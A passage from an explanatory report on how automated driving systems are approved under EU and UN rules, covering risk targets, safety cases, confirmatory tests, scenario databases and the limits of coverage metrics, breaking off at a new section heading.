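Even a careful team can overlook something, and two teams could produce different lists for the same hospital. The regulation sets no minimum number of scenarios. It suggests that assessors analyse coverage (the share of relevant situations or parameter ranges that the tests contain) and set minimum thresholds for it, but it does not specify any thresholds.

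### How much risk is acceptable

Under the regulation, an ADS poses unreasonable risk if it raises the overall risk to occupants and other road users above that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. The manufacturer must turn this definition into measurable acceptance criteria, and a footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) as a suggested value. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

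By the rule of three, showing on the road that a system meets the suggested target would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night would need 34 years to do this. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, a full year's registrations under the small-series limit, would need about five and a half years if each drove ten hours a day. The limit reduces the harm that a mistaken approval could do, but it also slows the collection of evidence that could show the mistake.

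A manufacturer therefore has to work from scenarios. Suppose it allots a tenth of the permitted risk, 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, to hard cut-ins. Its traffic data suggest that the vehicle will meet one every 1,000 hours and that one in 100 of the resulting collisions would kill someone. The system may then collide in at most one in 1,000 hard cut-ins:

10⁻³ cut-ins per hour × 10⁻³ collisions per cut-in × 10⁻² deaths per collision = 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour

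About 3,000 simulated cut-ins without a collision would support that claim if the simulation was realistic and the engineers had not used those cut-ins to tune the software. But the result also depends on the manufacturer's estimates. If hard cut-ins are ten times as common as it estimated, the same 3,000 runs would be consistent with ten times as many deaths.

The regulation requires a criterion for each safety-relevant scenario as well as an overall target. With only an overall target, a system that behaved dangerously at junctions could still pass by driving very safely on open roads.

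### What the authority examines

The manufacturer gives the approval authority a short information document and a fuller package describing the system, its ODD and its safety concept (the measures meant to keep it safe). The confidential hazard analysis, which must also cover how the manufacturer identified relevant scenarios, can stay on the manufacturer's premises, where the authority may inspect it. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder for an assessor to study the analysis at length or compare it with a competitor's.

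Assessors spot-check whether the argument is logical and whether the vehicle contains the measures the argument describes. They must be competent in the standards ISO 26262, which covers hazards from faults, and ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its processes for managing safety from design to the end of service. The certificate for this system is valid for up to three years.

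The authority then runs or witnesses physical tests. These include most of the situations in the track tests for lane keeping systems, plus crossroads, roundabouts, roadworks, officers' hand signals and a right turn across the path of a cyclist riding straight on. As under No. 157, the authority chooses the parameters and may add scenarios, and simulation cannot replace the physical tests. The authority also checks how the vehicle responds to simulated faults in individual units.

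These powers are considerable but limited. For example, the authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's expertise with its own. It can examine the team's documentation and repeat tests physically, which is probably a better check on the results.

### Valet parking as a case for a fixed list

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March 2026, added the technical requirements that the European Commission considered necessary before allowing valet parking systems in unlimited numbers. It caps the speed at 30 km/h and replaces the 2022 rule's collision limits with a stricter duty to avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that cuts in, crosses or is in the system's path in the direction of driving.

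This demand is realistic at such speeds. Excluding reaction time, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 5.8 metres from 30 km/h and about 0.6 metres from 10 km/h. The manufacturer must set a lower maximum speed where the car park requires it.

The tests are unusually specific. In one, testers place the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight positions, including behind a curve, in a parking space and within the first metre of a ramp's constant slope. The manufacturer specifies this object, which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A system that could not detect a crawling toddler might therefore pass in all eight positions with a dummy of an older child. The approval authority can prevent this, because it sets the pass and fail criteria and can require tests under additional conditions. The manufacturer must comply with the authority's requests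 for additional scenarios, whereas the 2022 rule only allows such scenarios to be run.

Other tests are harder to prepare for. Testers randomly place objects in the car's path that are difficult for sensors, such as ones with a uniform surface or little contrast with the background. They also disconnect a sensor, interrupt the wireless connection and cause a fault in the car park's equipment.

A detailed list of scenarios suits valet parking better than most kinds of automated driving, because the cars move slowly, the operator controls much of the environment, and stopping is nearly always a safe response. An automated bus on a city street has none of these advantages.

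### The UN's multi-pillar method

The UN's working party on automated vehicles began developing a more general method after its creation in 2018. *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), from the French transport ministry's DGITM, reports that the working party's validation group combined scenarios with audits, simulation, track tests and tests in real traffic. The UN calls these methods pillars. Its 2026 rules also require monitoring after vehicles enter service.

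Each method makes up for weaknesses in the others. For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked ambulance in front of the hospital shuttle. A simulator can run 10,000 versions of this event, but its images may differ from what a real camera records. A track test uses the real camera and brakes, but testers may have time for only 20 runs. If the shuttle brakes on the track as the simulator predicted, the assessor has more reason to trust the thousands of other simulated runs. The EU rule already requires manufacturers to compare simulations with physical tests, estimate the remaining uncertainty and leave safety margins for it.

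Driving on the hospital's roads shows how real pedestrians behave around the shuttle, although few will step out dangerously during a test. An audit can reveal whether engineers investigated failed runs or ignored them. Monitoring can find problems that the earlier checks missed, but by then the public is exposed to them.

The methods are less independent than they look, because several may draw on the same scenarios. If nobody thought of a patient on a trolley, the case will be missing from both the simulator and the test track, and the auditor will find complete records of the other tests, which won't reveal the omission. Only driving on the real site, or an assessor who thinks of different scenarios, is likely to reveal the gap before approval.

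### What manufacturers submit under the 2026 rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States. It can also be used in countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

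According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a Japanese delegate who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum that the drafts relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. An annex still lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, much like the sample table in the EU rule.

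According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the draft GTR requires the manufacturer to provide evidence of its safety management system, test environments, safety case and monitoring arrangements. The manufacturer must also describe how it selects scenarios to cover the reasonably foreseeable situations that the ADS will encounter, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the safety case as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For the shuttle, one claim might be that it handles pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles at least as well as a competent and careful driver. The evidence might be 10,000 simulated runs, 20 track runs and a month of video from the hospital's roads. The argument would need to connect the evidence to the claim by explaining why the simulated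 pedestrians are typical of those on the site, why the track results support the simulator, and how the manufacturer decided what a competent and careful driver would have done.

An assessor can question each of these steps. For instance, a month of video from July contains no icy pavements and may contain few pedestrians with umbrellas. The manufacturer could provide more evidence or exclude icy conditions from the ODD.

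The comparison with a human driver also leaves room for judgement. No. 157 provides two performance models, and the choice between them can change how many collisions an authority excuses. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes guidance from July under which manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard of a competent and careful driver. They may use a modelled driver, a description of good behaviour or both, and the guidance treats no approach as better than the others. Two manufacturers could therefore use different numerical thresholds to meet the same written standard.

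### What the assessor checks

Under No. 185, the approval authority reviews the safety case. The GTR leaves this task to an assessor designated under each country's system. The assessor audits the manufacturer's processes, reviews its argument, and can also run confirmatory tests of the assessor's own choosing to check the manufacturer's evidence.

These tests can reveal whether the evidence is reliable but, as with the track tests under No. 157, a few dozen passes are weak evidence of the vehicle's overall safety. The assessor can learn more by comparing each result with the manufacturer's prediction. If the shuttle repeatedly stops two metres beyond the point predicted by the simulator, that casts doubt on thousands of simulated results, even if it hits nobody.

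The procedure can continue after a failed confirmatory test. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the assessor gives the results to the manufacturer, which runs the same tests. If its results are consistent with the assessor's, the manufacturer develops a remedy and provides evidence that it works. If the results differ, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next.

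This is fair to the manufacturer, since a faulty dummy or a badly timed run could cause an apparent failure. But the manufacturer also learns exactly which case to repair. A later pass on the same test would be weak evidence that the underlying problem is gone, so the assessor would do better to test variations that the manufacturer has not seen.

### When the rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the type-approval agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object, until the end of January 2027. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force the same day. It does not bind countries that have objected. In June, UN News gave an estimate of about one month, which does not fit this timetable.

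The June vote established the GTR but does not by itself oblige any manufacturer to follow it. NHTSA explains that each member country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must notify the UN if it decides it cannot. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that China told the UN working party it was preparing national rules based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

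### The dispute over who chooses the scenarios

The European and UN rules divide the choice of scenarios differently between regulators, manufacturers and assessors.

| Rule | Who chooses the scenarios | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| No. 157 | The regulation lists them; the authority picks the values and may add tests | Formulas and general duties, with performance models as guidance |
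| EU 2022/1426 | The regulation lists a minimum; the manufacturer generates more; the authority picks test values and may add tests | Listed limits and criteria that the manufacturer defines |
| EU 2026/481, valet parking | The regulation lists basic tests; the manufacturer selects the relevant ones; the authority may require more | Criteria that the authority sets, based on the regulation |
| No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | The manufacturer selects them for its safety case; the assessor chooses confirmatory tests | A convincing case that the ADS matches a competent and careful driver |

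Shortly before the UN vote, participants were still debating how far assessors could go beyond the manufacturer's selection. In April 2026 SAE, an engineers' association that writes industry standards, proposed that assessors be able to identify scenarios missing from the manufacturer's tests and request evidence on them (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Under the proposal, assessors could also vary the starting conditions, parameter ranges or assumed environment of the tested scenarios, and consider what the vehicle does at and beyond the edge of its ODD.

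The proposal contained safeguards for manufacturers. The two sides would agree on the protocols for additional tests, and variations would have to be reasonable and compatible with the manufacturer's test tools. The compatibility requirement could become a loophole. A manufacturer whose simulator cannot reproduce low sun could object to a simulated test with low sun, which might be the condition in which its cameras fail. The assessor would then have to test for low sun on a track or road.

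Three days later the European Commission submitted an explanation of how assessors select confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the selection depends on the system, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case, and the assessor may also consider the system description, the safety concept and the manufacturer's claims. The tests may be virtual and may take place inside, outside or at the boundary of the ODD. Starting from the safety case works well for finding false claims in it but less well for finding omissions, which SAE's proposal addresses directly.

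Much of this debate has been about a guidance and interpretation document that accompanies the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a draft from May was meant to explain the rules without adding obligations. Experts dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes at a July meeting in Brussels, and in September the working party sent a revised version to the UN's forum for discussion in November. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). No. 185 could take effect more than a month earlier, so the first authorities to use it may have to rely on a draft of the guidance. Even without explicit guidance, an authority that finds a scenario missing can refuse approval if it considers the safety case unconvincing.

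In a September 2026 note summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain found that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. It asked whether to keep, align, simplify or remove the assessment section. A new UN working group, due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026, will consider amendments. A separate workshop lets countries compare how they apply the rules.

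Supporters of a fixed list can argue that it makes results comparable. Outsiders can also check whether an authority tested the listed situations, and a small authority can run the tests without having to judge a long technical argument from a company that knows far more about its product. But developers can learn the list, and it is hard to write one that suits both a hospital shuttle and a motorway truck. In a 2025 document on functional scenarios, DGITM calls wide coverage of situations the major challenge of the scenario-based approach and singles out "fuzzy" requirements, such as how to merge into traffic from a side road.

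A safety case can fit each vehicle and its roads. It can also use what the engineers know about their system's weaknesses, which no regulator could put on a general list. But the manufacturer has an interest in choosing scenarios that the system handles well. It may also do so unintentionally, for example if its recordings contain little snow because its test drivers usually stayed in on snowy days.

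A safety case does not remove the risk of overfitting either. A company that selects its own scenarios, tunes its software until it passes them and then submits the results is overfitting to a private catalogue instead of a public one, and outsiders are less likely to notice which scenarios are missing. Requiring the company to explain its selection helps, but only if someone competent examines the explanation.

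That competence may vary between countries. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements also apply to authorities that accept another country's approval, and Britain replied that they apply only to the authority granting it. A weak assessment in one country could therefore let a vehicle into many others. Assessment may also become harder as manufacturers adopt end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing a manoeuvre. Japan has warned the UN group that it is difficult to see how such systems reach their decisions. Assessors then have less basis for judging whether good results in the tested scenarios will carry over to others.

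The EU's 2022 approach seems stronger in principle than either a fixed list or a safety case alone, because it combines a public minimum list with the manufacturer's own scenarios and tests chosen by the authority. SAE's proposal would bring the UN rules closer to this, but without the numerical limits in the EU's list. In both systems, an assessor needs information about traffic in the ODD that does not come from the manufacturer to find a missing scenario.

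## How scenario databases are built and what their coverage figures mean

An assessor who suspects that a safety case leaves something out can compare it with a scenario database, a searchable collection of traffic situations, many of them taken from recorded driving. Several European organisations run such databases, and researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much they cover. These coverage figures measure how much of a particular list or set of recordings the scenarios cover, so a figure of 95% does not mean that only a twentieth of real traffic is missing. The same recordings can also produce very different percentages.

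### One cut-in, from sensor to test

The Dutch research institute TNO extracts scenarios from recorded driving for its database, StreetWise. The steps below follow *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024), but the cut-in used as an example is invented.

Suppose a test car is driving on a motorway at 110 km/h when a car from the right-hand lane moves in 22 metres ahead of it at 95 km/h. The test car's cameras and radar record the manoeuvre. On-board software turns the raw signals into a list of objects and tracks each one's type, position, speed and direction. StreetWise uses only this list, which takes up about a hundredth of the space of the raw signals and does not depend on who made the sensors. A satellite positioning signal links the list to weather records and to a map that supplies the number of lanes and the speed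 limit.

Without the images, the other car appears in the object list only as a car at a certain position, even if it was hard to see against a low sun. The scenarios are therefore suited to testing the software that decides how to drive, which is TNO's focus, but not to testing whether a camera would have recognised the car.

Algorithms then search the list for activities such as braking or changing lane. The other car moves from the middle of one lane to the middle of the next, so it is labelled "changing lane left", while the test car is labelled "following lane". Because the other car ends up directly ahead of the test car, the software classifies the episode as a cut-in. Categories can overlap, so the same few seconds may also count as "approaching a slower vehicle".

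Automatic sorting can go wrong, and few operators could check every entry by hand. In *scenario.center*, Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein (2024) of RWTH Aachen University checked 150 of the 59,253 scenarios that their software had found at four urban junctions, and all 150 were correct. By the rule of three, the error rate is probably below 2%, but almost 1,200 entries could still be wrong. This kind of check also cannot reveal manoeuvres that the software missed.

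Next, StreetWise fits simple curves to the recorded movements and stores their parameters. For the example, it might store four numbers: speeds of 110 and 95 km/h, a gap of 22 metres and a lane change lasting 4 seconds. These would not show whether the other driver hesitated halfway across. In a study of the UN's lane keeping rule, De Gelder and Op den Camp found that such omissions can change whether a simulated vehicle crashes.

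Once the database contains thousands of cut-ins, engineers can estimate how common each value is. One widely used method, kernel density estimation, places a small bump over every recorded value and adds the bumps together:

f(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(x − xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the recorded gaps and K is a bump with an area of 1. The curve is high at gaps that drivers often left. A gap of 21.5 metres gets a value similar to those of nearby gaps, even if nobody recorded it.

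The method needs far more data as the number of parameters grows. If engineers divide each of four parameters into 10 intervals, there are 10,000 combinations, and 3,000 recorded cut-ins leave at least 7,000 of them empty. Researchers therefore often assume that the parameters are independent, according to the review *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025). But drivers cutting in probably leave longer gaps when they are much slower than the car behind. A model that ignores this will produce too many short gaps at large speed differences and make the tested system look more dangerous than it is. Ignoring other connections between parameters could make the system look safer than it is.

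The engineers now draw a new set of values, perhaps 104 and 88 km/h, 17 metres and 3.5 seconds. Nobody recorded this exact cut-in, but it resembles real ones. Software writes it to a file in OpenSCENARIO, a standard format that many simulators can read, and describes the road in a companion format, OpenDRIVE.

Most cut-ins drawn at random are easy to handle. To save simulation time, testers can draw dangerous ones more often and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If they draw a certain kind of cut-in 20 times as often as it occurs on the road, they count each collision it produces as one-twentieth of a collision.

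Testers can also replay the original cut-in, but the other vehicles then follow their recorded paths whatever the tested system does. If the system brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind may run into it. Schuldes and colleagues offer a version in which a driver model takes control of the other vehicles when such a conflict arises, so the result depends partly on how realistic that model is.

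TNO also estimates how much its risk figures depend on the particular recordings. It repeatedly draws random samples from the recorded scenarios and recalculates the risk each time. The results vary less as the data grows. This variation does not reflect simulator errors or situations missing from the recordings.

### Scenarios from experts, accidents and traffic rules

Recorded driving shows how often a situation occurs, but only if a sensor captured it. The French transport ministry's guide *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (DGITM, 2022) lists three other sources of scenarios: the system's own design process, accident records and risk analyses.

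Accident records are the best source on which situations injure people. In 2018, NHTSA drew up about 50 functional scenarios from an analysis of what typically happened before crashes. But the records mainly cover human drivers. An automated vehicle may fail in situations that people handle without thinking, such as driving past a cyclist painted on the back of a van, and such situations rarely appear in accident statistics.

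Experts can describe situations that no car has recorded. In the French method, they list possible road layouts, manoeuvres, road users and objects that block the view, and combine them. Six manoeuvres, eight kinds of road user and five kinds of obstruction already give 240 functional scenarios. Listing the combinations does not show how common each scenario is.

Traffic rules are another starting point, and the most general rules cover the widest range of situations, according to DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024). For example, the principle of not surprising other road users applies whenever the vehicle changes lane or brakes with someone behind it, but someone still has to decide what counts as a surprise.

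The same paper describes a seminar in September 2024 at which French officials and technical experts wrote their own lists. They had lists from several countries and research projects to work from, but still came up with scenarios that those lists lacked. The seminar's lists included a cyclist who falls off in front of the vehicle and a child who runs into a junction after a ball. The existing lists seem to have been far from complete, since a single meeting could add to them.

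TNO therefore combines recordings with expert knowledge. Engineers can take a recorded cut-in and add an object from a different recording to create a realistic situation that nobody has observed. They then have to estimate how often this situation occurs, because they can't count it in the recordings.

### Four European databases

The best-known European databases differ in where their scenarios come from and in what they offer to contributors.

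| Database | Source of the scenarios | Roads | Access and reasons to contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreetWise (TNO, Netherlands) | Recordings from cars, drones and roadside cameras, combined with expert knowledge | Mostly motorways, some urban | Online search and download of tests; partners get scenarios from places where they have not driven |
| Safety Pool (University of Warwick, UK) | Functional and logical scenarios in its own description language, including ones extracted from data | Motorway and urban | Incentives for organisations that share scenarios |
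| ADScene (France) | Recorded driving, sorted into predefined logical scenarios | Motorways | Grew out of a French research project, MOOVE; no public demonstration version as of 2024 |
| scenario.center (RWTH Aachen, Germany) | Recorded driving | Motorway and urban | Public demonstration version |

Much of this comes from a comparison by Schuldes and colleagues, who built scenario.center and rated it the most complete. They point out that Safety Pool cannot merge the parameters of two separate left-turn scenarios into one distribution, so a user cannot see how common a particular gap is across all left turns.

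The comparison gives no sizes for Safety Pool or ADScene, and the figures for the other two are for different things. The StreetWise figure is for categories, of which it recognises dozens automatically. The scenario.center figure is for individual scenarios, and the 59,253 in its demonstration come from 13,499 recorded paths of road users at four junctions. Dividing the same recordings more finely would increase that total without adding any recorded traffic.

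TNO's maturity scale is more informative than a total count. At level 1, someone has only thought of a category. At level 3, software can detect it in recordings, and at level 5 there are accurate statistics on how often it occurs. By 2024, categories at level 3 or higher covered most motorway scenarios, but urban traffic needed more work. An assessor can use a category at level 1 or 2 as a reminder to ask about a situation, but not to calculate risk.

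Companies have reasons not to share their recordings, which can reveal how their sensors work. TNO argues that extracted scenarios avoid this problem because they contain only the surrounding traffic and no confidential details of the test car. A company might still hesitate to share scenarios in which its system failed, which would be among the most useful to others.

None of the four is a compulsory part of type approval. The EU rule requires scenarios but doesn't prescribe a database. EU guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, includes an appendix on generating scenarios and measuring coverage. Safety Pool and ADScene have the closest links to government. DGITM describes Safety Pool as Britain's national database and reports that the government commissioned the University of Warwick to lead research on driving scenarios. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade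 magazine, quotes Emmanuel Arnoux of the French car industry's joint platform as saying that a scenario library, probably ADScene, plays a key role in building France's approval framework.

The documented uses of StreetWise and scenario.center are mainly in development and research, although TNO also worked with Singapore's transport authority on a catalogue of 67 scenario categories for that country's roads. A manufacturer can cite any of these databases in a safety case. An authority could draw its own tests from one, but the manufacturer may already have tuned its system on very similar cases if it used the same database for development.

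### How SUNRISE links them

TNO considers it practically impossible for one organisation to collect enough scenarios for an ODD that covers several EU countries. Even after millions of kilometres, recording cars still encounter new situations. Most databases cover only one region or country, and each has its own format.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes a shared search layer for scenario databases, developed by the EU-funded SUNRISE project. A user enters the ODD once, for example motorways in France and Germany at up to 130 km/h. The search layer passes the request to every connected database and collects the matching scenarios. Each database stays with its owner and needs only one connection to the shared layer. The project's page on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, *Safety assUraNce fRamework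 for connected, automated mobIlity SystEms*, also lists a first European library of open-access test cases among the results.

Finding scenarios in several databases is easier than combining their statistics. Suppose one database contains 9,000 cut-ins from dense traffic around Paris and another contains 1,000 from rural Brandenburg. If engineers simply merge them, 90% of the cut-ins come from Paris, which is misleading for a truck that will drive only in Brandenburg. Some recorders add another bias by saving data only when a driver brakes hard, so their cut-ins are unusually dangerous. Engineers have to weight each source to match the planned ODD, so they need to know how its owner collected the data.

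In 2025, a successor project, SYNERGIES, was developing measures of how representative a selection of scenarios is, and a way to record each search so that others could reconstruct it. An assessor could use such a record to see whether a manufacturer had included night driving in its search.

### What a coverage percentage measures

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes four coverage metrics. One compares the scenarios with a description of the ODD, and the other three compare them with the recordings they came from.

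The comparison with the ODD uses tags, which are labels for relevant features such as rain or trucks. The user decides how many examples, n, each category should have of each tag. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, then

coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The minimum prevents a surplus in one place from hiding a shortage in another. A very small database with two categories and three tags might contain these numbers of scenarios:

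| | Car | Truck | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 40 | 12 | 3 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 55 | 9 | 0 |

If the user wants 10 examples of each, the cells contribute 10, 10, 3, 10, 9 and 0. That makes 42 out of a possible 60, or 70%. The same database scores 83% if one example is enough and 38% if the user wants 50. Even a score of 100% would not guarantee that the database contained a truck cutting in during rain, because the formula counts each tag separately.

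The simplest of the other three metrics is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. The second is the share of relevant road users, such as all vehicles within 50 metres, that play a main part in at least one scenario. The third also accounts for how long they do so. If a van drives close to the test car for 20 seconds but belongs to a scenario for only 5 of them, it counts fully in the second of these metrics and as 25% in the third.

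De Gelder and colleagues tested the metrics on highD, a set of drone recordings covering more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They sorted the traffic into 10 categories and used 18 tags. Every category had at least 10 examples of every tag, so the tag coverage for n = 10 was 100%. The only vehicle tags were "car" and "truck", so a lack of motorcycles could not have lowered the score.

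About 75% of the recorded moments belonged to a scenario. In the rest, no other vehicle was nearby or none was doing anything that fitted the 10 categories. De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised this figure to 100% without any new recordings. A crude division into "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would also have given 100%, without describing what the other vehicles did. Detection errors can also raise the figure, because ordinary driving that fits no category counts as covered if the software mistakes it for a cut-in.

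These percentages are most useful for finding gaps. The zero in the small table above, for example, shows that the operator needs to record braking in the rain. The percentages are much weaker evidence that a database is complete. The three metrics that start from recordings cannot detect anything the recordings lack, and the tag metric cannot detect a feature that has no tag. The ODD may also differ from the conditions a vehicle meets, for instance when snow falls on a shuttle whose ODD excludes snow. De Gelder and colleagues leave measuring that difference to future research.

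### What a choice of parameters leaves out

Coverage within a single category raises similar problems. One metric in the 2025 review checks each parameter separately. Suppose testers want to cover eight speeds from 60 to 130 km/h and eight gaps from 5 to 40 metres. They could pair the lowest speed with the shortest gap, the next speed with the next gap, and so on. Those eight tests use every speed and every gap, so both parameters score 100%. But they include only 8 of the 64 combinations and leave out, for example, a 5-metre gap at 130 km/h.

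Testers also have to decide where each parameter's range ends. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a lane keeping system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. According to the review, Nakamura and colleagues proposed treating the values that make up 99% of the estimated distribution as foreseeable. In highD there was about one cut-in every 13 km, so excluding 1% of them leaves out about one every 1,300 km. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drove 300 km a day would meet more than 200 of the excluded cut-ins a day. Some would be harmless, such as those with unusually long gaps, but the rest would include the hardest cut-ins.

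TNO's alternative starts from how often a vehicle may meet a cut-in outside the tested range:

cut-ins per hour × share outside the range = permitted frequency

At 100 km/h, the highD figure corresponds to roughly 7 cut-ins an hour. If cut-ins outside the range are permitted only once in 10,000 hours, only one cut-in in 70,000 may fall outside it. With about 3,000 cut-ins, highD is much too small to show where that limit lies. Engineers can extrapolate from the most extreme recorded values using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for rare events, but the result then depends on an assumption about values nobody has observed.

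### Saturation curves

As a recording campaign goes on, new types of situation turn up less and less often. A saturation curve plots the number of types found against the amount of driving. A flat curve does not prove that the collection is nearly complete.

An experiment by Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) shows why this can be wrong. They simulated 100 drives of five minutes each, with random weather and up to 200 vehicles, and analysed each drive from every vehicle's viewpoint. They cut the resulting 1,104 hours of driving into 113,767 segments, then sorted the same segments in several ways.

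| Features that define a type | Share of possible types found |
|---|---|
| Roads, signs and the vehicle's own manoeuvres | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Other vehicles and pedestrians | 72% |
| Roads and manoeuvres together with other road users | 48% |
| All features together | 26% |

In the first row, the curve reached 100% after 12,233 segments, with 100,000 remaining. Anyone looking only at that curve would have stopped recording early. With all the features combined, 3,702 types never appeared. The total includes every combination the classification allows, so some of the missing types may be impossible, and 26% is probably too pessimistic.

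When Schallau and colleagues classified segments by both the road and the other road users, 15 of the 175 types they observed accounted for three-quarters of all segments. More driving would therefore have closed the gap only slowly, because most new segments would have belonged to those same 15 types.

In this experiment, the chosen features determined the number of possible types. In real traffic the total is unknown, so nobody knows where the curve should level off. A flat curve may mean that the collection is nearly complete, or that the cars keep recording the same roads. The 2025 review describes a method by Glasmacher and colleagues that estimates the total by fitting a mathematical curve to the growth so far and extrapolating it, so the estimate depends on the curve they chose.

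### Estimating what is missing

The Good–Turing formula, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, avoids the need to know the total. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a type that is not yet in the collection:

chance of a new type ≈ N₁ / N

N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. To see why this works, suppose we remove one observation at random and treat it as the next to arrive. It is new to the remaining collection only if its type occurs nowhere else, which is true of N₁ of the N observations.

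Suppose a database contains 10,000 observed situations, and 50 types of situation occur only once. The chance that the next situation is of a new type is then about 50/10,000, or 0.5%. If a single missing type made up that whole 0.5%, it would already have appeared about 50 times. The missing share must therefore consist of many rare types, so finding any one of them would do little to reduce it.

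The estimate does not measure severity. The missing situations could be a mattress on the hard shoulder or a driver on the wrong side of the road. If a shuttle meets 10 situations an hour, it will meet one of a missing type about every 20 hours. Under the EU's suggested target of one death per 10 million hours, at most one in 500,000 of these encounters could be fatal, even if the shuttle caused no deaths in any other situation. The formula cannot show whether the shuttle stays within that limit. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, addresses scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous, but N₁/N measures only how common the unknown ones are.

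The result also depends on what counts as a type. If 10,000 recorded cut-ins are all treated as a single type, no type occurs only once and the estimate is zero. If engineers also distinguish the kind of vehicle, the weather and several ranges of speed and gap, perhaps 400 types occur once and the estimate rises to 4%. If they measure every gap to the millimetre, nearly every cut-in is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. It makes sense to separate types where the tested system starts to behave differently, and that varies between systems. A one-metre difference in the gap hardly affects software that controls the brakes, while the colour of the other car may affect software that interprets camera images.

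The formula also assumes that future situations come from the same kind of traffic as the recorded ones. If a hire company brings 5,000 electric scooters to a city that had none, the database contains no situations involving them, but the estimate stays at 0.5% until someone records new traffic. The estimate also stays the same when a manufacturer takes a vehicle to another city, until someone records traffic there.

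Observations also may not be independent. Researchers who treat every vehicle in a recording as the test car, as in highD, can count one event several times. If ten drivers swerve around the same fallen ladder, the database has ten observations of that type from one event. The type no longer counts as seen once, so the estimate of what is missing is too low. Operators can avoid this by counting each event once.

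### The French ministry's account of the limits

DGITM has promoted the systematic generation of scenarios since 2022, so its criticism of the method deserves some attention. In the 2024 paper, it states that generating scenarios does not in itself demonstrate safety. A large collection does not prove that the designers have thought of every reasonably foreseeable situation, that they have given the system a response to each one, or that the response is safe. For example, a manufacturer could generate a million pedestrian scenarios for a shuttle that brakes too late in all of them.

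The ministry is also cautious about fixed lists. If a regulator derives a list from a large set of generated scenarios, it needs a mathematically sound way to choose which to keep, and DGITM considers this difficult. If experts write the list, they will find it hard to document that it is representative, especially of the most severe situations. And if passing the listed scenarios counted as proof of safety, the regulator would become responsible for choosing the right ones, whereas EU law makes the manufacturer responsible for considering everything reasonably foreseeable.

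DGITM therefore suggests using a list as a warning signal. If a manufacturer's design does not account for a listed situation that can occur in the system's ODD, the assessor has good reason to suspect that the manufacturer has overlooked others too. For this purpose, the list can stay at the functional or logical level. The manufacturer would identify the most severe cases in each family of scenarios, and testers could then pick concrete cases at random within those limits.

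The evidence on coverage supports this more modest use of a list, because a list with gaps can still expose a careless design. The proposal's assumption that a system that can handle the most severe cases can also handle milder ones is weaker. It holds better for braking than for predicting what people will do, since a pedestrian who dawdles at the kerb may be harder to predict than one who runs straight across. Random tests of milder cases could reveal such failures if testers run enough of them.

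## What the rules demand in situations nobody listed

Vehicles will meet situations that are not in the scenario catalogue, however long it is. The European and UN rules are meant to cover these situations with general duties, audits, limits on where a system may drive, stopping as a fallback, and reports from vehicles in service. Most of these measures work only if someone imagined the danger beforehand or the system notices that something is wrong. In several incidents involving driverless taxis in American cities, neither foresight nor the system's own detection was enough.

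### Known and unknown hazards

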